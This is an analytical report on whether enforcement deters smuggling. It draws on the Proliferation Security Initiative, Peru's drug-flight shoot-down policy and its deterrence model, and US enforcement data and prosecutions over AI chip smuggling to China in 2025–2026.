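Even if the initiative caused every one of the 50 interdictions, that would not show that it deters. The National Institute Press monograph, whose authors include former officials who helped create the initiative, makes the fullest case that it does. All the officials they interviewed considered it a powerful deterrent. Their claim depends on four premises:

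1. Governments stop a larger share of shipments than they would without the initiative.
2. Traffickers notice the higher risk.
3. Some of them respond by shipping less, and not just by shipping differently.
4. Other traffickers do not make up the difference.

Governments plausibly stop a larger share of smuggled shipments than they did before 2003. By mid-2009 members had held 37 training exercises, and by 2010 the United States had signed agreements with 11 countries that make it quicker to board ships under their flags. Those countries include several of the world's largest shipping registries. But these figures measure capability, and nobody has published an interception rate from before or after 2003.

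There is better evidence that traffickers noticed the initiative. According to the monograph, they began to avoid member countries' ports and waters, as well as ships registered in countries with boarding agreements, and to send their most sensitive cargoes by air. Mark Valencia, a critic of the initiative, accepts part of this. In the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2007), he writes that the focus on interdiction has "no doubt" constrained some of the trade, or at least forced traffickers to change tactics.

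But a change of tactics is displacement, and air freight is harder to intercept than sea freight, so the change may have lowered the interception rate. The monograph also reports that some traffickers gave up or cut back, but it doesn't identify any of them. It uses the cancelled Syrian flight to show how hard it is to count cases where traffickers are "deterred or prevented". That flight is better described as a blocked attempt, because it was planned but failed for lack of a route. It is unknown whether the cargo later travelled another way.

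Denmark's ambassador in Washington, Ulrik Federspiel, did make a claim about the total flow. He said in May 2005 that missile shipments had "fallen significantly" since the initiative began, though Boese quotes no figures from him. A fall would not necessarily mean that traffickers were deterred. Libya had abandoned its longer-range missile programme at the end of 2003, and losing a customer also reduces the potential flow.

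The monograph compares sceptics of the initiative with people who doubted nuclear deterrence during the Cold War, when success also meant that something did not happen. The comparison overlooks an important difference, which is that everybody would have known about a nuclear attack, so historians could be sure there was none and only had to explain why. The small number of interdictions does not establish that little smuggling took place, because traffickers who succeeded had every reason to keep quiet.

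The officials the defenders interviewed may have seen intelligence that they could not publish. An intercepted message in which a broker called off a deal for fear of a search would be much better evidence than any count. The monograph also acknowledges that deterrence is harder to measure and prove than interdiction. Stephen Rademaker, another State Department official, was right to object in 2005 to judging the initiative by its number of successful operations, but he offered no other measure when he said life had become "much more complicated" for traffickers. In 2015 the Arms Control Association credited the initiative with "a clear contribution" to stopping proliferation, while acknowledging that many of its successes were not public.

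Some of the criticism has the same flaw as the claims of success. Valencia suggests that 30 interdictions in three years is a poor result, because a Stanford database records an average of 65.5 nuclear trafficking incidents a year. The interdictions equal about 15 per cent of three years' incidents at that average, but this is not an interception rate, because the initiative also covers missile parts and chemical and biological weapons. Interdictions would also be few if the initiative had deterred traffickers. His stronger point is that no objective measure of success or failure exists. On the public evidence, the initiative probably changed how traffickers shipped their goods, but nobody can say whether it reduced how much they shipped.

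### "No evidence" of chip diversion

On 17 May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". His reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025), were that the hardware is too large to smuggle easily and that customers know the rules and monitor themselves. A Grace Blackwell system, Nvidia's flagship at the time, can contain 72 GPUs and weighs nearly two tonnes. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘There’s no evidence’* interpreted his remark as referring specifically to that product.

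Liaw's group allegedly sent $510 million worth of servers to China in the weeks before Huang spoke, and prosecutors did not bring charges until March 2026. If the allegations are true, evidence of a very large flow took most of a year to emerge. The servers' size was not much of an obstacle either, since the group allegedly sent them as ordinary freight in unmarked boxes. The rack that turned up in a Shanghai data centre in 2026 was also large, holding 72 chips.

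Huang made a stronger claim in November 2025, before he changed his mind, saying that Nvidia had "chased down every single concern" about diversion, according to IBTimes UK's *'I Counted Every One of Those Chips'*. That may well be true, but a search that only follows up on concerns can't put an upper limit on diversion elsewhere, even if it finds nothing.

Nvidia chief Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*. Earlier that week, he had conceded in a closed interview with House members that some chips had reached China, according to a congressman quoted in Engadget's *Jensen Huang admits NVIDIA AI chips were shipped to China*.

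His explanation also shows why the earlier statement was weak evidence. He told the senators that the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to AP's *Jensen Huang concedes that Nvidia chips have been smuggled*. A company that mostly watches its direct customers would probably have seen no evidence of diversion in 2025, whether it was rare or common. In his written testimony, he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to customers it suspected of planning to divert them. This is also weak evidence, because it could be true even if customers Nvidia did not suspect diverted a great many chips.

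Huang still maintains that Nvidia has found no evidence of smuggling by Megaspeed, the Singapore company under criminal investigation, and Megaspeed says its business was lawful. On 29 October 2026 Huang said Nvidia had studied the company's chips and "counted every one". In December he told the Senate that computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up, and that "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia may have found every chip it was able to look for. But if Megaspeed chose which boxes Nvidia could open, those boxes were not a random sample, and finding the right chips in them is little evidence about the others.

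## Whether a low interception rate can deter most smugglers

If most smugglers quit once the risk of capture passes a few per cent, a government can stop most of a trade while intercepting very little of it. *Deterrence Effects and Peru's Force-Down/Shoot-Down Policy* (Anthony, Crane and Hanson, 2000) makes the fullest case that this has happened. It was written for the Pentagon's drug policy office by researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US Defense Department. It studies the small planes that carried coca base, a half-processed form of cocaine, from Peru to laboratories in Colombia. In March 1995 the Peruvian air force, with American help, began shooting down planes that refused to land. By the end of the year most of the flights had stopped.

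### The air bridge from Peru to Colombia

At the trade's peak, about 60 flights a month carried 80 per cent of the coca bound for American users. Peru had only two fighters to send against them and relied on American radar and intelligence to find the planes. The United States withdrew that help in May 1994 because officials feared legal liability if somebody used American data to shoot down a civilian aircraft. The help resumed in Peru in March 1995, after Congress changed the law. Under the new procedure, a fighter could shoot down a suspect plane only after signalling it to land and firing warning shots.

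Anthony and colleagues track two ratios from 1991 to early 1998. The first is the interception rate, the share of flights that ended with the plane seized, shot down or crashed while fleeing. The second is the tonnes that reached Colombia by air as a share of the tonnes Peru could have supplied, which the CIA estimated from satellite surveys of coca fields.

| Period | Patrols | Planes intercepted per month | Interception rate | Share of potential flow that crossed |
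| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mar–Oct 1991 | Little American support | 0.1 | 0.25% | 70% |
| Nov 1991–Apr 1992 | American support, some unapproved shooting | 1.5 | 3.6% | 41% |
| May–Dec 1992 | Reduced American support | 0.8 | 1.2% | 96% |
| Jan 1993–Apr 1994 | American support, tight limits on shooting | 1.0 | 2.3% | 93% |
| May 1994–Feb 1995 | Almost no American support | 0.7 | 1.9% | 95% |
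| Mar–Nov 1995 | Shoot-down policy | 1.9 | 13% | 23% |
| Dec 1995–Nov 1996 | Brief lapse, then patrols resumed | 0.7 | 7.6% | 14% |
| Dec 1996–Jun 1997 | Patrols, plus raids on Colombian laboratories | 0.6 | 11% | 8% |
| Jul 1997–Jan 1998 | Patrols | 0.3 | 7.1% | 9% |

Before 1995 the patrols seldom stopped more than 2.5 per cent of known flights, and for most of that time nearly everything Peru could export still got through. The main exception was the operation that began in November 1991, in which Peruvian pilots sometimes fired on planes without American approval. The operation ended after the pilots hit an American military aircraft and killed one of its crew.

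According to the study's summary, an average interception rate of 13 per cent from March to November 1995 deterred another 64 per cent of flights. Later rates of 7 to 12 per cent kept air traffic below a tenth of its old level.

The 64 per cent seems to be an arithmetic slip, and it understates the effect. About 77 per cent of the potential flow did not cross in those nine months, and 77 minus 13 is 64. But the 13 per cent is a share of the flights that took off, and the 77 per cent is a share of all the flights that the crop would have filled. On the study's own figures, about 260 of every 1,000 potential flights took off. Patrols stopped 30 of those and 230 arrived. The other 740, or 74 per cent, never left. (The 13 per cent is a little higher than 30 out of 260 because it includes an allowance for interceptions that nobody could verify.)

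Whether the interception rate was low also depends on the denominator. Patrols stopped only 3 per cent of potential flights, and the study recommends roughly that figure to military planners. But pilots who actually flew faced a risk of about 12 per cent per flight. At that rate, a pilot who planned six flights had a 46 per cent chance of completing them all.

### A formula for willingness

To explain why so many pilots stayed at home, Anthony and colleagues reused interviews from 1989. Researchers at Rockwell International, working for the US Customs Service, had questioned 112 drug smugglers in ten prisons. They asked separately what risk of being caught, of being convicted and of being imprisoned would stop a smuggler: 1 in 10, 1 in 5, 2 in 5, 4 in 5 or certainty. The prisoners answered once for themselves and once as they thought a former associate would.

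When the penalty was prison, 20 per cent would still have smuggled at a risk of 1 in 10, 10 per cent at 1 in 5, and 5 per cent at 2 in 5. Each time the risk doubled, the number willing to take it halved. The formula that Anthony and colleagues fitted to the answers is

W(P) = (Pmin / P)^1.03 when P is above Pmin

W(P) = 1 when P is at or below Pmin

where P is the interception rate and W is the share of smugglers who are still willing to go. Pmin is the deterrence threshold, the risk below which smugglers carry on as if there were no risk. A shipment succeeds only if somebody attempts it and nobody stops it, so the share of the potential flow that enforcement thwarts is

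1 − (1 − P) × W(P)

The threshold depends on what the smuggler stands to lose:

- about 2 per cent or less if the patrols may kill him (the Peruvian data gave a best estimate of 1.2 per cent)
- 2 to 5 per cent if he has been in prison and expects to go back
- 5 to 13 per cent if he has never been in prison, judging by what the prisoners said about their associates
- 13 to 30 per cent if he would lose his boat or plane
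- 30 per cent if he would lose only the drugs

Take a threshold of 5 per cent and an interception rate of 10 per cent. W is (0.05 / 0.10)^1.03, or 0.49, so about half of the smugglers quit. Nine in ten of the others get through, which is 44 per cent of the potential flow, and enforcement thwarts the remaining 56 per cent. With the same threshold and 1,000 potential flights, other interception rates give these results:

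| Interception rate | Flights attempted | Flights intercepted | Flights that arrive | Share thwarted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| 10% | 490 | 49 | 441 | 56% |
| 20% | 240 | 48 | 192 | 81% |
| 100% | 46 | 46 | 0 | 100% |

In the last row, 46 smugglers set out even though they know they will be caught. Some prisoners said they would do this, because one trip could earn their families more than they would have made in lawful work during the whole sentence.

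### A level count of seizures

As the interception rate rises from 5 to 20 per cent, arrivals in the table fall by four-fifths, but seizures fall only from 50 to 48. Above the threshold, the model predicts that attempts shrink almost exactly as fast as the interception rate grows, so the number of seizures stays close to Pmin times the potential flow rather than falling to zero. A count near zero would be a bad sign, because an agency that seized five shipments out of a potential 1,000 would have an interception rate of 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the threshold, and would have deterred nobody.

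Peru's record is fairly close to this prediction. In the operations with American support, patrols intercepted 25 planes in the 22 months before the shoot-down policy and 31 in the 35 months after it. The difference is small enough to be chance, so interceptions alone would not have revealed that traffic had fallen by about four-fifths or more.

Anthony and colleagues also write that when cocaine is not transported "there are few seizures", which sounds more like a fall in the number of seizures. That agrees with their formula if "few" means few compared with the amount not shipped. There could also be few seizures if smugglers stay away after patrols ease off, and the study offers some evidence that they do. From July 1997 to January 1998, the patrols intercepted two planes, about 0.6 per cent of potential flights, yet about 90 per cent of the potential flow did not cross. The suggested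 reason is that traffickers knew the air force could step up its patrols again, so they had little incentive to rebuild a network of airstrips, buyers and bribes that they might soon lose.

If deterrence lasts like this, a successful campaign could be followed by almost no seizures. But the estimated threshold of 0.6 per cent is based on only two interceptions and has a standard error of 0.4. The best estimate from the periods of lethal enforcement is 1.2 per cent, so the difference could easily be chance.

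An earlier episode suggests that the fear wore off quickly. American support lapsed in December 1995, after nine months of the shoot-down policy. Flights rose to 22 that month, from six or fewer in each of the previous three, though this was still only about half the old traffic.

### How much the prisoners' answers can support

The lowest risk the prisoners were asked about was 10 per cent. The thresholds of 2 and 5 per cent come from extrapolating the curve to lower risks until willingness reaches 100 per cent. If 20 per cent are willing at a risk of 10 per cent, and willingness doubles whenever the risk halves, then everybody is willing at about 2 per cent.

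A curve with no threshold fits the same answers almost as well. The formula W = 1 / (1 + 40P) gives 20, 11, 6 and 3 per cent at the four risks short of certainty, and the prisoners' answers were 20, 10, 5 and 3. At a risk of 2 per cent, this curve implies that 44 per cent of smugglers have quit, while the threshold model implies that none have.

Other evidence gives some support to the idea of a threshold. In 1993 and early 1994, when Peru's patrols worked under tight limits on shooting, they stopped 2.3 per cent of flights without any measurable fall in traffic. But the traffic estimates were uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so a small deterrent effect could have gone unnoticed. Builder (1993), in *Measuring the Leverage*, reviewed a dozen historical campaigns to block supplies or contraband and suspected that such campaigns may have "break points" where costs suddenly escalate,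 though he warned that this may happen to the interceptors instead of the smugglers.

Anthony and colleagues also cite Coast Guard data on illegal fishing, where violations in two districts fell almost in inverse proportion to enforcement. These data are better evidence for the slope of the curve than for the threshold.

The 30 per cent threshold for losing only the drugs has the weakest support. It is roughly the average loss at which the prisoners thought an owner would give up, so many owners would presumably quit earlier. The answers to that question did not follow the model's curve at all. When Anthony and colleagues fitted the curve to them anyway, they got thresholds of 6.6 and 8.6 per cent.

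Prisoners' predictions of what they would do are also doubtful. In the interviews by Layne and colleagues, 94 per cent of the men who answered said they would have carried on with a 10 per cent chance of arrest, compared with 39 per cent of the Rockwell prisoners when the chance of being caught was 10 per cent. The samples and the wording differed, but a gap that wide makes it hard to base a threshold on either set of answers.

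The Rockwell answers are inconsistent. On average, the prisoners put their own chance of being caught at 30 per cent per trip. The curve fitted to their other answers implies that only about one in eight would have smuggled at that risk, yet all of them had. Anthony and colleagues think the 30 per cent may reflect chagrin at being in prison. That is plausible, but the same chagrin could have made the prisoners claim that a small risk would have stopped them, which would make every threshold too low. The associates' higher thresholds may be closer to the truth for active smugglers, as the interviewers thought.

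Finally, the model assumes that smugglers know the real risk, or at least that the risk they perceive is proportional to it. Their decisions depend on perceived risk, which Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, treats as the most important influence on whether people break rules. He also reports researchers' view that deterrence is a costly way to achieve minor gains in compliance, so a policy that stopped three-quarters of the flights on a route would be a remarkable exception.

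### Whether the patrols caused the collapse

The study adjusts its raw data for more than 20 sources of uncertainty, including missed flights, the purity of the coca and the amount that Peruvians consumed. Some of these adjustments depend on assuming part of what the study is testing. Anthony and colleagues estimate how many flights the radar missed when American support was weak by assuming that traffickers were shipping nearly everything they had. This assumption helps to reduce the shortfall for May 1994 to February 1995 from 25 per cent in the raw data to less than 4 per cent, so the finding that almost nobody was deterred in those months partly depends on it.

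The figures for 1991 are a more serious problem. Between March and October the patrols intercepted only one plane, but 30 per cent of the potential flow is missing from the adjusted data. Fear of interception can hardly explain that, so the method can apparently produce a large shortfall when there is almost nothing to deter smugglers. The study attributes the result to the early stage of the operations and leaves the period out when it estimates the threshold.

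The drop in flights after March 1995 is too large for errors like these to explain. Detected flights fell from 36 a month before the policy to 15 a month during its first nine months, and to about two a month by late 1997. Even if the radar was missing half of all flights by then, which the study accepts is possible, there were only about four a month.

Showing that fear caused the collapse is harder. The Peruvian data lie close to the model's curve, but they could do so even if no pilot was afraid. Suppose a small air force intercepts one plane a month however many fly, and traffic falls from 60 flights a month to 6 because Colombian buyers lose interest. The interception rate rises from 1.7 to 17 per cent. Traffic falls to a tenth while the risk rises tenfold, which is the inverse relationship in the formula. Anthony and colleagues note that a roughly constant number of interceptions keeps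 the data on the curve, but they treat this as a lesson for planners rather than a weakness in the test.

Another possible explanation is that the air force killed or captured the pilots, which would be disruption rather than deterrence. The study rejects this because flights fell by about 23 per cent a month in 1995, while patrols stopped only 12 per cent of flights. But 12 per cent is the risk per flight, so if each pilot flew twice a month, about 23 per cent of pilots would be lost every month without anyone quitting. Fear would then be needed only to explain why new pilots did not replace them.

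The lapse in December 1995 is much better evidence. Traffickers flew 22 loads in one month, even though it was the start of the rainy season, when dirt airstrips are harder to use. They could hardly have done this if most of the pilots had been dead or in prison, or if the Colombian buyers had gone. The pilots, planes and cargo must have been available all along, and the patrols were holding them back.

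The timing also counts against other explanations. Anthony and colleagues say that a glut of unsold coca had already built up in Peru by April 1995, before Colombian police arrested leaders of the Cali cartel, one of the main cocaine organisations, between June and August. A fungus that destroyed coca crops in 1991 and the capture of the Shining Path guerrillas' leader in 1992 came too early to explain a sudden fall in 1995.

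The study also reports that all the officials its researchers met in Lima agreed that losing the air bridge had caused the coca market to collapse. This is weaker support, since many of them worked for the agencies behind the campaign. The same institute had been too quick to credit interdiction before, according to the National Research Council's *Informing America's Policy on Illegal Drugs* (2001), which rejected the conclusions of the institute's 1997 price study. In this case, though, the flights stopped when the shooting started and partly resumed when it paused, and none of the rival explanations accounts for both.

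### Rivers, Brazil and Colombian fields

After the shooting began, traffickers also moved coca by river and road, and in short flights through Brazil, which had no radar, so fewer flights did not necessarily mean less smuggling. Anthony and colleagues reply that river transport was slow, costly and dangerous, and that farmers would not have abandoned their fields if they could still have reached buyers. By 1999 Peru's coca cultivation had fallen by 66 per cent, which is good evidence that other routes out of Peru did not replace the air bridge.

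Traffickers did replace some of it. The study estimates that by 1998 about 160 tonnes a year were going to other markets. Some of this travelled to Colombia by river or on flights that evaded the controls, and some went to Europe. The study counts these diversions as successes because they kept traffickers from their most profitable option, but they are still displacement.

A bigger difficulty is that growers in Colombia planted more than 56,000 hectares of coca between 1994 and 1998 to make up for the lost Peruvian supply. Anthony and colleagues stress that this cost about $140 million and packed the crop into smaller areas, which they expected to be easier to attack. But they also say that Colombian traffickers had kept production roughly constant after four years. The shoot-down policy deterred most flights on one route, but it may have done little to reduce the world's cocaine supply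 beyond the first few years. Builder found a similar pattern in several of his historical cases, where success on one route may have pushed contraband onto others that were harder to block.

### Chip brokers and chip buyers

The threshold of 1 to 2 per cent has the most operational data behind it, but it doesn't apply to chip smugglers because they don't risk being shot down. The nearest equivalent for a broker who has never been in prison is 5 to 13 per cent. A company that expects only a fine may be more like the drug owners, who treated losses as a business cost.

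We can't tell from Peru how much the severity of the penalty matters, because the interception rate rose about sevenfold just as the penalty became lethal. Durlauf and Nagin find long prison sentences hard to justify on deterrence grounds, so threatening chip brokers with longer terms might not do much to lower the interception rate needed to deter them.

The buyers would be even harder to deter, so deterrence is more likely to work on the brokers. A company in China that is beyond the reach of American courts risks its money and the servers, much as the owner of a drug shipment risks the load. If deterring it took a 30 per cent interception rate, officers would have had to stop about $153 million worth of the servers that Liaw's group allegedly sent to China in three weeks.

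But scaring off most brokers might not stop most of the chips. A plane from Peru usually carried 500 to 700 kilograms, so traffickers needed a pilot for every load, and losing three-quarters of the flights meant losing about three-quarters of the coca. A single broker can handle hundreds of servers, so if three out of four brokers quit, the fourth may be able to take over their customers.

He could also charge more. Pilots' fees rose from under $20,000 a flight to more than $200,000, comparable to the value of the coca on board. A $200,000 fee would be less than 3 per cent of the $7.6 million value of the 27 servers in the Californian indictment. The prisoners wanted four or five times the pay for three times the risk, and about ten times the pay for four times the risk. Many refused even at those rates. Coca traffickers in Peru struggled to pay such rates, but a chip buyer could afford them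 for the few brokers who would accept.

The air bridge was also unusually easy to watch. Most of the airspace was a no-fly zone, and a small plane without a flight plan stood out on radar. Later some traffickers filed flight plans, and the authorities lacked the resources to check them all. Smuggled servers have travelled with ordinary-looking paperwork from the start.

Peru's two fighters could also keep intercepting about one flight a month as traffic fell, which made each remaining flight more dangerous. Customs officers who rely on tips will probably receive fewer of them when there is less smuggling. Anthony and colleagues warn that the interception rate then stops rising and traffic settles at a lower level instead of collapsing.

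The largest difference is that a Peruvian pilot met interception and punishment at the same moment, and a chip broker may not. The formula can allow for this if P in the willingness function becomes the chance of punishment:

share thwarted = 1 − (1 − interception rate) × W(chance of punishment)

Suppose officers never intercept anything, but 10 per cent of attempted consignments eventually lead to the broker's imprisonment, and the threshold is 5 per cent. Enforcement then deters 51 per cent of the potential flow. Out of 1,000 potential consignments, brokers attempt about 490, and 49 of those lead to imprisonment. In this version of the model, strong deterrence is compatible with a record of zero seizures, but not with a record of almost no punishments.

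A 10 per cent risk of interception deters brokers only if they believe the risk is that high when they decide whether to ship. Even in Peru, where the people who sent a plane knew at once if it failed to return, traffic took most of 1995 to fall. A broker who knew about the alleged shipments in the Liaw case would have gone almost a year without seeing anyone charged.

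## What prosecutions, penalties and staffing figures can show

The US government publishes figures on export-control charges, convictions, fines, checks and agents. These figures measure the work that enforcement agencies did, but the amount of smuggling it prevented is much harder to observe. Still, if fear of punishment can deter smugglers even when nobody seizes their goods, punishment records should be a better guide to deterrence than seizure records.

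### How BIS counts deterrence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a number for deterrence. One performance indicator in its *BIS FY2025 Congressional Budget Submission* (2024) adds actions "resulting in a deterrence or prevention of a violation" to cases that led to a criminal or administrative charge. Another indicator counts end-use checks.

| Fiscal year | Deterrence, prevention and charges | End-use checks |
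| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 1,802 | 1,171 |
| 2020 | 1,667 | 987 |
| 2021 | 2,018 | 1,030 |
| 2022 | 1,864 | 1,151 |
| 2023 | 1,846 | 1,509 |
| Target for 2023 | 1,600 | 830 |

The first column can't measure deterred smuggling, because BIS has no record of people who never tried to smuggle. At most it counts attempts that BIS blocked. It also mixes successes with failures, since a charge usually means that somebody broke the law. The total can therefore rise because BIS prevented more violations or because it prevented fewer.

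BIS's deterrence total also depends on staffing. BIS says it beat its 2023 target because of contractors and extra staff it hired with emergency money for Ukraine. More agents therefore produce more recorded deterrence, whether or not smugglers notice them. The total barely changed between 2019 and 2023, even though the United States introduced the AI chip controls and sweeping restrictions on trade with Russia in that period, which greatly expanded what could be smuggled. The total probably reflects how much work BIS could handle.

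The following year's figures are no better as evidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) reports more than 3,000 "outreach, liaison, and direct-action activities" in a year and credits them with preventing diversion. A count of visits to companies is not evidence that the visits prevented diversion, though they may well have prevented some. The submission also lists more than 2,600 seizures, but these cover everything BIS controls, not only AI chips.

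Congress's auditors have criticised this kind of reporting for two decades. GAO's *Export Controls* (2006) found that BIS had no measures for judging objectively how well the system protected American interests. GAO's *Export Controls* (2012) reported that arrests in export cases at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) rose from 151 in fiscal year 2006 to 505 in 2010, while convictions rose from 116 to 221. GAO noted that arrests do not show whether criminal operations have been impeded, and that arrest targets may encourage agents to pursue less significant cases. It recommended that the agencies measure progress towards preventing or deterring illegal exports. BIS was still using its combined count in 2024.

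BIS beat its 2023 target for end-use checks by more than 80 per cent, but audits have found problems with their quality. According to the law firm Parker Poe (2026), the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that BIS was not effectively monitoring some checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong. A separate audit, the same office's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), found that BIS needed to strengthen its checks to stop restricted shipments to Russia and Belarus.

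### Fines and staff

In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told a House committee that the agency's penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The increase is real, but 2024 was a low starting point. In fiscal year 2023, BIS imposed about $303 million in administrative penalties, of which $300 million came from one company, the disk-drive maker Seagate. The annual total depends mostly on whether BIS finished a very large case that year.

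Large fines may still deter large companies. Kessler argues that too many businesses used to treat export controls as a cost of doing business, and that this has changed. But the three recent settlements he listed concerned chipmaking equipment, chip-design software and, in Bosch's case, micro-electronics and automotive software. A broker who buys AI servers through a shell company has much less to lose from a fine than Bosch does.

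The Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has argued that new BIS agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). In its budget request, the agency promises that major cases will rise in "number, scope, and consequence" and that deterrence will be "unmistakable", as quoted in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Fines could cover the agents' cost while deterrence improves for a few years, as new agents work through old leads. In the longer run the two goals conflict, because an agency that deterred most violations would have few violators left to fine.

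That point is probably some way off. In 2025 the average BIS field agent had 23 cases, compared with 6 to 10 for FBI and Homeland Security agents doing similar work. A backlog this large makes the number of finished cases a poor guide to smuggling. Suppose agents can finish 50 cases a year and receive 200 good leads. If smuggling halves and leads fall to 100, they still finish 50. Even very successful deterrence would not lower the number of finished cases until the backlog ran out.

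Convictions have long been low. According to GAO, BIS investigations led to between 16 and 40 a year from 2006 to 2010, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump* gives 36 for 2020 and 50 for 2021. These figures cover all controlled goods.

Staff numbers have grown faster. The enforcement unit gained 76 positions between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, for a total of 247, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). It had 299 in 2026, and the administration has asked for 669, along with an increase in overseas enforcement officials from 25 to 65. More agents should raise the chance of punishment, but not necessarily for chip smugglers. GAO reports that BIS spent much of its extra money from 2022 and 2023 on the controls against Russia and on a new office for telecommunications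 supply chains.

### The chip cases of 2025 and 2026

The table covers the main cases, and most of its contents are allegations. Only two people in it, Alan Hsu and Ting-Wei Sun, are known to have admitted guilt, along with Hsu's company.

| Case | Dates of conduct | Arrest or charge | Value or goods | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Oct 2024–May 2025 | Hsu: May 2025; two others: Nov–Dec 2025 | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in Oct 2025; charges against the two others |
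| Janford Realtor | From 2023 | Nov 2025 | Hundreds of chips and ten supercomputers | Charges against four people |
| Supermicro | Oct 2023–Dec 2025 | Mar 2026 | $2.5 billion in purchases, of which at least $510 million went to China in three weeks | Sun pleaded guilty in Oct 2026; Liaw pleaded not guilty; a third man is a fugitive |
| Greg Lui | 2023–2024 | Oct 2026 | More than $300 million | Charges against Lui |
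| Taiwan | 2025 or later, when the B300 was on sale | Sept 2026 | Nvidia B300 chips | Charges against nine people |

The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes Operation Gatekeeper. Hsu, who ran a company near Houston, falsified shipping papers and received more than $50 million from China to fund hardware purchases. The Wire China reports that he had agreed to buy over 7,000 chips from the computer maker Lenovo, which said the buyer had falsified his identity. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash, about a third of the value of the scheme. That share is high for one network, but it doesn't show what share the government seizes from smugglers in general.

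Maruccia reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that the four people in the second case allegedly used a front company, Janford Realtor, and paid one supplier $2 million. The details of the Lui case and the Taiwanese indictment come from *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* in Tom's Hardware.

Sun, a broker in the Supermicro case, admitted obstructing justice and conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea establishes his own guilt, but not that Liaw took part or that all $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China.

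The values in the table do not add up to a meaningful total, since they mix purchases, attempted exports and deliveries. The Supermicro purchases are worth more than five times as much as the Gatekeeper and Lui cases combined. A chart of smuggling charges by value and year would therefore show a large peak in 2026, mainly because prosecutors brought that one case in March.

### The delay between offence and charge

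The table also shows how long smugglers could wait for a charge:

- Lui's case began at least 21 months after the alleged conduct ended.
- The Janford charges came almost two years or more after the alleged scheme began.
- In the Supermicro case the gap was 29 months from the alleged start, and about ten months from the $510 million worth of shipments.
- The man who tried to buy 1,100 servers in the names of two Thai companies also went 29 months between his first order and the charges.

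These gaps are normal for export cases. GAO reported in 2012 that ICE's investigations often took two to three years on average.

The exception is Hsu, whom agents arrested in May 2025, according to KEDT (2025), the same month the scheme ended. They may have moved so quickly because the authorities had detained some of the hardware. Prosecutors allege that another defendant discussed what story to tell to get it released. A detained shipment gives investigators evidence straight away, whereas without one they have to reconstruct the route from company records. If that explains the quick arrest, a low interception rate also makes punishment slower. But agents may instead have found the hardware because they were already watching the network.

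The true delays are probably longer than these, because the cases known today are disproportionately the ones that were uncovered quickly. A 2025 scheme that takes investigators three years to uncover will not appear in any table until 2028. For the same reason, a small number of charges over conduct in 2026 is not yet evidence that smuggling has fallen. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that David Peters, the head of enforcement at BIS, supports extending the time limit for bringing export cases from five years to ten. That would allow more charges, but the additional ones would come more than five years after the conduct.

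### What the threat is worth to a broker

Delay weakens deterrence because most people care less about a loss several years away than about the same loss today. The broker discussed earlier would make $200,000 on a consignment and regards a conviction as a loss of $4 million. If investigators identify 10 per cent of such brokers and courts eventually convict 30 per cent of those, as in the earlier example, his chance of conviction is 3 per cent. Suppose also that he would be sentenced four years after the shipment. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gives Sun's sentencing date as 8 September 2027, which is almost four years after that scheme allegedly began.

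With a delay of t years, the expected penalty becomes

p × f / (1 + r)^t

where p and f are the chance of conviction and the punishment, as before, and r is the rate at which the broker discounts the future. A rate of 10 per cent is typical of a fairly patient businessman, and 30 per cent of a man in a hurry.

| Chance of conviction | Immediate punishment | Four years later, 10% discount rate | Four years later, 30% discount rate |
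| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | $120,000 | $82,000 | $42,000 |
| 0.6% | $24,000 | $16,000 | $8,000 |

With immediate punishment, a 3 per cent chance of conviction is enough to make the broker prefer a lawful deal worth $150,000. If he is impatient and the punishment is four years away, smuggling is worth $158,000 to him, so he turns down the lawful deal. In the second row, investigators are assumed to identify only 2 per cent of brokers, which makes the threat so small that he would smuggle even if punishment were immediate.

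The probabilities are invented, because nobody knows what share of chip brokers investigators identify. The assumed loss of $4 million from a conviction may also be too high. Conspiracy to violate the export control law carries up to 20 years in prison, but in June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). If brokers expected similar sentences and counted a conviction as a $1 million loss, every figure in the table would fall by three-quarters.

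A long delay also gives the broker time to repeat the offence. After 20 consignments he has earned $4 million, which equals his loss from a conviction. If the court does not take the money back, he could break even despite being certain to be punished eventually.

But the example leaves out what a defendant suffers before conviction. Liaw had to post a $5 million bond, and the two other Gatekeeper defendants were in custody when prosecutors announced their case. These hardships come sooner than a sentence, so the table somewhat understates the threat.

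### The inspection game

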